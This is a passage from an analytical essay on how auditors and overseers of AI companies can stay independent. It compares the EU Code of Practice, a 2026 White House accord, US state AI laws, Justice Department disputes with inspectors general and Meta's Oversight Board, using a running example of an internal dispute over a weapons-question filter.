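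Independent evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for their management. They must also be "free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", and their contracts must include safeguards for this. This is the closest the Code comes to barring a company's rulings from binding a reviewer's judgement. If an outside evaluator found that the filter was too weak, the committee could disagree but could not require the evaluator to agree with it.

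The company must attach any available report from these evaluators to its Model Report, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over whether to publish. The company can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the company's reasons for going ahead but need not include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office might have only the company's account for up to three weeks.

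After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against them for what they find or publish, provided they follow certain rules on security and disclosure. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publishing the findings would materially increase the risk, which might well be true of a method for defeating the filter.

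Employees have none of these rights. The assurance team probably knows more about the filter than an outside evaluator, but its members have no right to publish, and no clause lets them reach their conclusions free of the company's control.

### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The document is only a page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers:

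1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated".
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

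Lawyers have described the second layer differently. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any issues. The National Law Review describes one that determines whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems. A team that repairs a control can't then give an independent opinion of it. The Accord's wording allows either version, but a company that wanted a real audit function would have to choose the one in the National Law Review.

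The fourth layer would improve on OpenAI's current policy, which gives safety staff no guaranteed route to the SSC. If OpenAI follows the Accord, an independent board committee will get reports from the people who test the controls and the people who run them, so the directors should hear both sides of the filter dispute.

It is less clear what they would have to do about it. The committee must ensure that the company fixes "any issues identified", but the Accord does not say whether a problem counts as identified when the assurance team reports it or only when the directors agree. If a report is enough, the assurance team could in effect force the company to improve the filter. Otherwise, the directors would decide. As the National Law Review points out, the Accord also doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so the committee need not delay a launch.

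### Working as intended and working well enough

Under the Accord, the outside auditor checks whether the controls operate as intended. The obvious reading is that "intended" means intended by the company, since it designed the filter. If the committee intended the filter to block 95% of dangerous questions, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works. The assurance team never disputed that the filter meets this target. It thinks the target is too low, but on this reading the auditor has no duty to consider the target.

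The Accord can also be read more broadly. It calls for "robust" internal controls and describes some of their purposes, such as preventing models from hacking into systems. An auditor could reasonably argue that a filter with too low a target isn't robust, whatever its designers intended. The Accord doesn't forbid this reading, but it also doesn't protect an auditor who adopts it, and a company could write the narrower reading into the auditor's contract.

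The company could also choose an auditor who is unlikely to object. Unlike the EU Code, the Accord uses the word independence without defining it. The National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standards for their independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their findings. The company could therefore keep the filter dispute from the public without breaking the Accord, but it should not hide the dispute from the board committee.

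The Accord is not legally binding either. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The companies accepted in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Until then, directors, employees and the press are most likely to notice whether a company has kept its commitments, and directors and employees will usually have much better information than the press.

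### The first deadlines

Trump administration officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and is to announce by the same day how it will introduce the internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

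The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which is a little awkward. An auditor who starts work early in January may have to choose between the company's criteria and their own, and the company will probably prefer that they use the company's.

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. If the Forum writes those standards, the companies will have helped set the rules for their own audits. That is a weakness, but a shared standard could still be better than none. If the whole industry had agreed on a 99% target for filters, a committee at one company could not quietly lower it.

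Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings between the companies to set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. This may make the companies cautious about agreeing on anything that might delay a product, such as a strict standard for safeguards.

### What US state laws add

State laws apply even to companies that have signed no voluntary agreement. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what governance practices ensure that it carries out these processes. The developer chooses those practices, so it can let the committee decide about the filter. As enacted, the law does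 not require a separate assurance team or a hearing before the directors.

SB 53 also doesn't require an outside audit, so it raises no question of what an auditor must accept. If a company and its critics read a framework differently, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state attorney general can take the matter to court. The court would then weigh the company's interpretation as an argument, and the committee's ruling would not settle the matter.

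The law is more useful to individual members of the assurance team. Employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The company may not prevent or punish such reports. A reviewer who thinks the filter would let an amateur build a weapon might meet this test, but one who merely prefers 99% to 95% probably would not.

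Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The directors could therefore hear about the filter even if the committee had left the objection out of its papers. But if the reports are shared only quarterly, the company may have released the model by then.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could violate this rule by announcing that all its reviewers were satisfied with the filter when some were not. If it said only that it considered the filter adequate, it could rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because the committee believes its ruling, the company could probably leave out the reviewers' disagreement as long as it didn't deny it.

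Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these audits add will depend on the standard auditors apply. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its framework, and accepts the developer's reading of it, would approve the filter. An auditor allowed to interpret the framework independently could find that 95% falls short of what it promises, and one allowed to apply an outside standard could find that the framework itself is too weak. Even an auditor with no financial ties to the company might have to use its definitions.

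Crowell & Moring describe California's 2026 auditor legislation as creating a process to validate AI auditors. Validation could fill one of the Accord's gaps by establishing who is qualified. It would make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who favors it, but a qualified auditor's contract can still bar them from questioning the committee's rulings.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to write and publish their own safety framework, but it also creates a state office to oversee them. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. A disagreement about a filter is not an incident, so the state might learn of it only after the filter had failed. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which according to Crowell & Moring covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party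 evaluation. If it passes, what evaluators must assess will matter more to the assurance team than how many evaluations the law requires.

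## Binding rulings at the US Justice Department and Meta's Oversight Board

Most AI laws and agreements don't specify whose reading of a safety rule an auditor must use. The same question has led to two public disputes between US Justice Department lawyers and government auditors. Meta has tried a different arrangement for its social networks, where an outside Oversight Board makes some decisions the company must carry out.

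### The government's lawyers and its auditors

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the rest of the executive branch (the president and the agencies under the president) what the law means. Its opinions are binding internally, though they don't set precedent as a court's do, as Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower's Complaint* explains. The office does for federal law roughly what the RSO does for Anthropic's safety policy.

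Inspectors general are the government's nearest equivalent to an internal audit function. Congress created them in a 1978 law, and many agencies now have one. They audit programmes, investigate misconduct, and report to the head of the agency and to Congress. The agency head supervises the inspector general but generally may not stop an audit. The head also may not assign the inspector general any of the agency's operating work, a rule much like the IIA's for auditors.

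So an inspector general has to judge the executive branch independently while being part of it and bound by its controlling legal opinions. This caused little trouble until one of those opinions dealt with the powers of inspectors general themselves.

### Whether "all records" means all

The 1978 law authorises inspectors general to see "all records" available to their agency that relate to the programmes they oversee. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, told a Senate committee that the department had never questioned this before 2010 (*Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, 2015). His office had used some of the department's most sensitive information, for example to review the September 11 attacks.

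In 2010 and 2011, lawyers at the FBI, part of the department, objected to sharing wiretap records, some consumer credit information, and material from grand juries, which decide in secret whether to bring criminal charges. Separate laws restrict the disclosure of each, and the lawyers thought those laws took priority. They also listed about ten other categories that might be off limits.

Horowitz eventually got the records he needed for the reviews he described, but sometimes months late, and usually only after he had personally complained to senior officials. For the three disputed categories, he needed permission from the attorney general or the deputy, who could give it only after finding that the review would help them manage the department. This test was awkward because a review can be very useful to Congress but not much help to the people it criticises.

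In May 2014 the deputy attorney general asked the Office of Legal Counsel to settle the matter. The office concluded in *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information Protected from Disclosure by Statute* (2015) that the department could share the records in most cases but not all. It could share the contents of a wiretap, for instance, if that would help officials enforce the law or supervise law enforcement programmes, but not for a review with little or no connection to law enforcement. The office relied on the conventional principle that a general right of access does not override a specific, carefully drafted limit unless Congress clearly says so. It added that it was deciding what the law allowed, not what access the inspector general ought to have.

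The office defined the permitted uses broadly, so The Intercept (2015) seems to have overstated the problem when it wrote that the opinion appeared to rule out many typical goals of oversight, such as finding fraud and cover-ups. The more serious problem was that the department's own employees would decide whether each request qualified. Horowitz said this turned the principle of independent oversight "on its head".

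Horowitz also thought the Office of Legal Counsel was being inconsistent. In 1998 and 1999, at the department's urging, two federal judges had found that his office's lawyers counted as "attorneys for the government", who may see grand jury material. The Office of Legal Counsel now decided that they did not. Yet lawyers in another internal unit, which investigates misconduct by the department's attorneys, kept their access. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that the attorney general could in principle let those lawyers conduct criminal proceedings, although Horowitz knew of no case in which they had done so.

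Other inspectors general expected agencies beyond the Justice Department to rely on the opinion. A council representing 72 of them wrote to Congress that the Commerce Department's inspector general had already failed to complete an audit because agency lawyers withheld records, citing guidance they said came from the Office of Legal Counsel. Preliminary research that Horowitz cited found more than 1,000 laws that restrict disclosure in some way, so other agencies would have many laws they could cite to withhold records. He also feared that employees would tell auditors less in case their agency later called the disclosure improper. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had a similar worry about their former colleagues.

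The department did try to reduce the delays. Perkins and Uriarte (2015), who gave the department's and the FBI's side, described an April 2015 procedure for getting the disputed records to Horowitz promptly. After the opinion came out, the department replaced that procedure with one that complied with the opinion.

### How Congress changed the rule

Congress had already barred the department in December 2014 from spending money to deny Horowitz timely access, but the FBI didn't change its position. The Office of Legal Counsel called Horowitz's reading of the spending rule "plausible" but held that the rule was not clear enough to override the three disclosure laws.

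In *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General to Certain Protected Information* (2016), the Office of Legal Counsel told the department that a later spending rule was clear enough to require it to disregard the three limits for the rest of that fiscal year. This is decent evidence that the office was following the text and not simply protecting its own department.

The permanent change came in December 2016 with the U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016* (2016). Inspectors general now have a right to timely access despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions them and limits their access. If a disclosure law doesn't mention inspectors general, the omission now counts in their favour, rather than against them as it did before the Act. The inspectors general's council, in *Congress Passes the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016*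 (2016), welcomed the end of any doubt about whether agencies and whistleblowers may legally give inspectors general sensitive information.

The new right has exceptions. When most inspectors general ask for grand jury material, the attorney general has 15 days to decide and must agree unless access would probably cause one of five listed harms, such as exposing a confidential source. The attorney general must explain any refusal to Congress within 30 days. The Justice Department's own inspector general doesn't have to use this procedure. But the Act made explicit that the attorney general can bar that inspector general from seeing certain sensitive information, for instance about a current criminal investigation, if necessary to keep it secret or to avoid significant harm to the national interest.

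An AI company could adopt the same approach without a new law. Auditors would see everything by default, exceptions would be limited to a short list, and a senior person would have to sign each refusal. The company could also copy the Act's requirement that inspectors general describe in their regular reports any attempt to interfere with their independence, including restrictive budgets and delays in providing records.

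But it would have to act faster than the government did. About six years passed between the FBI's first objections and the Act. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model every 110 days, and at that rate the AI industry would release about 20 in six years.

### The complaint about a president's phone call

The second dispute began in August 2019, when an intelligence employee complained about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president. The employee had heard from White House officials that Trump had pressed for an investigation of Joe Biden, a political rival.

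The law lets intelligence staff bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies and has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director on 26 August.

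The acting director's general counsel asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the complaint had to go to Congress. In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the office answered that it did not. An urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. The president is not part of the intelligence community, and the office did not consider a diplomatic call an intelligence activity. The office noted that the complaint had gone to the Justice Department's Criminal Division instead.

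Atkinson thought the complaint did fall within the director's authority, because protecting elections from foreign interference was one of the director's most significant responsibilities. The office's reading was probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but Atkinson's was closer to the law's purpose, which was to get serious warnings to Congress.

On 17 September, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee. "I understand that I am bound by the determination," Atkinson wrote, and he promised to follow it. He added that he disagreed with it and had sent the Justice Department his reasons. He had asked for permission to tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint but had not received it, so he left the subject out of the letter.

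This is an unusually clear case of a ruling that bound what an official did but not what he thought. Atkinson obeyed it and couldn't tell the committees what the disagreement was about, but they learned that he thought the lawyers were wrong.

The inspector general could write to them because a separate part of the law requires him to report any unresolved dispute with the director that affects his duties. This requirement applied whether or not the complaint was an urgent concern, so the ruling could not remove it. Anthropic's duty to hold an outside review of a heavily redacted report is less secure, because it depends on the company's own finding that a model has crossed a threshold.

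The letter seems to have worked. The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) later wrote that the acting director had supported Atkinson's decision to notify the committees, and that the notification started a process that "led directly" to the president's release of the complaint and the transcript of the call. A company's auditor can't count on a similar result, because few disputes about an AI safety threshold would attract as much attention as one about a president.

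### The inspectors general's protest

In October, Horowitz and about five dozen other inspectors general from across the government signed a joint letter of protest, according to Marco Eagle's *Government watchdogs rebuke DOJ's handling of whistleblower letter at heart of Trump impeachment probe* (2019). In the letter, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *CIGIE Letter to OLC Whistleblower Disclosure*, they complained that the office had "effectively overruled" Atkinson and could seriously undermine whistleblowers. They also wrote that the opinion undermined Atkinson's independence, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion That Ukraine Whistleblower Complaint Wasn't an 'Urgent Concern'* (2019).

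The office replied that the law entrusted Atkinson with deciding whether a complaint was credible, but gave nobody a controlling decision on whether it was urgent. Every officer with duties under a law must check that it applies before acting. That was a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why the office's view should have prevailed over Atkinson's, since he had also checked and reached the opposite conclusion. The complaint was not forwarded because the executive branch treats that office's reading as controlling.

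Congress changed this rule as well. Since March 2022, the inspector general has had "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* and the current text of the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. The definition of an urgent concern also no longer requires the activity to be under the director's authority. In effect, Congress let the inspector general decide what to review, as OpenAI could have let its Deployment Safety Board do.

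The director can still stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The inspector general may send the committees comments on the explanation.

### The argument for one controlling interpretation

The FBI case best shows the advantages of having a single controlling interpretation of the law instead of letting auditors ignore the lawyers and read it for themselves. An employee has a grand jury transcript that the inspector general wants. The inspector general's lawyers say the employee must hand it over, and the FBI's lawyers say that doing so could be contempt of court. Somebody has to give the employee one answer, because it's unfair to make the employee bear the legal risk of choosing.

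Having one interpreter also makes the rules consistent. Without one, the word "all" could mean one thing at the FBI and another at the Commerce Department. A single interpreter also makes clear who is responsible. Because the Office of Legal Counsel published its reasons, Congress knew which words to change in 2016 and again in 2022. If dozens of agency lawyers had quietly refused requests on different grounds, Congress would have found it much harder to know what to fix.

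Finally, people who can choose among interpreters, whether managers or auditors, will tend to choose the one who lets them do what they already want. The office's 2019 opinion cites a federal appeals court's finding that the Transportation Department's inspector general exceeded his authority by getting involved in a routine agency investigation. An auditor with no outside limit on their powers might gradually take over the work they are supposed to check.

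### Why the audited body should not be the interpreter

The inspectors general replied in 2015 that an auditor cannot do the job if the agency under audit decides what the auditor may see. The Office of Legal Counsel is part of the Justice Department, and its 2015 opinion answered a question from the deputy attorney general, one of the officials whose permission Horowitz had needed. The lawyers may have been entirely honest, but the department both asked and answered the question of how much its own auditor could see.

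This reply is right, but it conflicts less with the case for one interpretation than it seems to. Consistency requires a single final answer, but that answer can come from someone other than the audited body. Since 2022, the inspector general has still been the only controlling interpreter of "urgent concern" in the executive branch. In a company, the board could decide disputes about the audit function's powers, rather than the auditor or the oversight body.

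Also, only questions about what people should do need a single answer. An employee can't both hand over a transcript and withhold it, but a board can read two opposing opinions on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The earlier error calculation suggests that the second opinion is worth having only if its author is free to disagree.

### What company auditors lack

Inspectors general have a legal status that no company auditor has. The president appoints the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community with the Senate's consent. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The inspector general has direct access to relevant records and cannot be refused one solely because it is secret. Twice a year, the inspector general must certify whether that access was complete.

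A chief audit executive at an AI company has only the protections that the board, a contract or general employment law provides. The company also has no equivalent of Congress, which sits outside the executive branch and ended both disputes by rewriting the rule in the auditors' favour. If the board sides with management, an auditor may have no one else to turn to, except perhaps a regulator.

The auditor is also weaker because an AI company writes its own safety policy and may change it even after the auditor wins an argument about what it means. The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, interprets laws that Congress wrote and the executive branch cannot amend.

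An AI company could easily copy one of the inspectors general's protections, which is access to their own lawyers. Atkinson's post comes with a right to a lawyer who reports to the inspector general, and Horowitz's office had its own general counsel. They could contest a legal opinion in detail because their legal advice didn't come from the other side. An AI company's auditor who had to ask the company's legal department what the safety policy meant would find this much harder.

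### Which of the Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta

At the Justice Department, the organisation under review issued the ruling and the reviewer had to obey it. Meta's Oversight Board reverses this arrangement. Meta launched the Board in 2019, after several crises, to review how the company handles content on its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, describes its work.

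The Board can order Meta to leave a particular post up or take it down, and Meta must comply. It can also recommend broader changes, such as a clearer rule, but Meta is free to reject them. By mid-2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part". That leaves about 75 that Meta did not adopt at all, and "in part" could cover small concessions.

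The Board's decision on a single post binds Meta but has a limited effect on similar posts. Under the Board's original charter, Meta was to extend a decision to identical content in a parallel context only where this was technically and operationally feasible. A post that makes the same point in different words may need a new decision. The Board can only recommend changes to the underlying rules, which affect millions of posts, and Meta doesn't have to follow those recommendations.

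This division would be a serious weakness at an AI company. If an outside board could order the company to hold back one model but only recommend a different definition of "significant help" with biological weapons, the company could obey the order, keep its definition, and have the same dispute about the next model.

### The Board's money and information

Meta finances the Board through a trust. Yoshino and Lemos argue that a company must not be able to influence an overseer by "clawing back funding or penalizing members", and they want the funding to be irrevocable. This would protect money the company has already handed over. It wouldn't oblige the company to provide more when that runs out, so an overseer whose funding was due for renewal might still have a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

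Getting information is a harder problem. Board members can read a disputed post, but Meta holds the records that show how often it removed similar posts or how its staff applied the rule. Yoshino and Lemos list minimum requirements for an AI overseer, including fixed terms for members, published reasons and a duty to act. Given the Justice Department's experience, it is surprising that they don't include a right to see the company's records.

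An overseer's right to information would matter more at an AI company than at Meta. The main evidence in a dispute about a post is the post itself, but a model's danger may be visible only in tests that the company designed and ran. An overseer with binding powers but no right to the test results could approve a model based only on what the company chose to show it.

### Whether AI companies need overseers with binding powers

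In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos responded to an essay in which Dario Amodei called for both legislation and stronger self-governance by the industry. They agree that laws are necessary but think legislators will always be a generation of technology behind. In the meantime, they want AI companies to set up independent bodies that make specific, binding decisions and publish their reasons. Companies would also have to respond publicly to non-binding recommendations.

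Yoshino and Lemos call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "genuinely innovative" and note that directors it appointed now hold a majority on the company's board. But they complain that it works in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. They would prefer fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

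Both writers belong to the Oversight Board, which they recommend as a model. They disclose this and call the Board "far from perfect". Their main point is still a good one. A body that can only advise, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, depends on the goodwill of the people it advises, and giving reasons publicly would make it harder for either side to give way quietly.

The Board's record doesn't show that the same design would work for AI, though. Restoring one post costs Meta very little, while an AI company that held back a frontier model for three months could lose a great deal of money and its lead over competitors. Meta's compliance with more than 200 small orders is therefore only weak evidence that a company would obey a very large one. Taking down a post limits the harm it does, but a company can't recall a model's weights once someone has stolen or published them, so an AI overseer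 would also have to rule before a release.

An AI overseer would also need different standards from the Oversight Board's. Yoshino and Lemos want overseers to apply rules that the company can't change for its own convenience, and the Board relies on international human rights law. That law is useful in disputes about speech, but it doesn't specify whether a filter should block 95% or 99% of questions about biological weapons. An AI overseer would need technical standards from another source, and members who understood them. The geographical diversity that Yoshino and Lemos ask for would help more in deciding how much risk is acceptable than in checking whether a test was sound.

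A company with such an overseer would still need an independent auditor, because an overseer that approves releases can't audit its own decisions. The auditor would have to be free to report that the overseer was wrong, and the overseer couldn't be allowed to choose which of its records the auditor saw.
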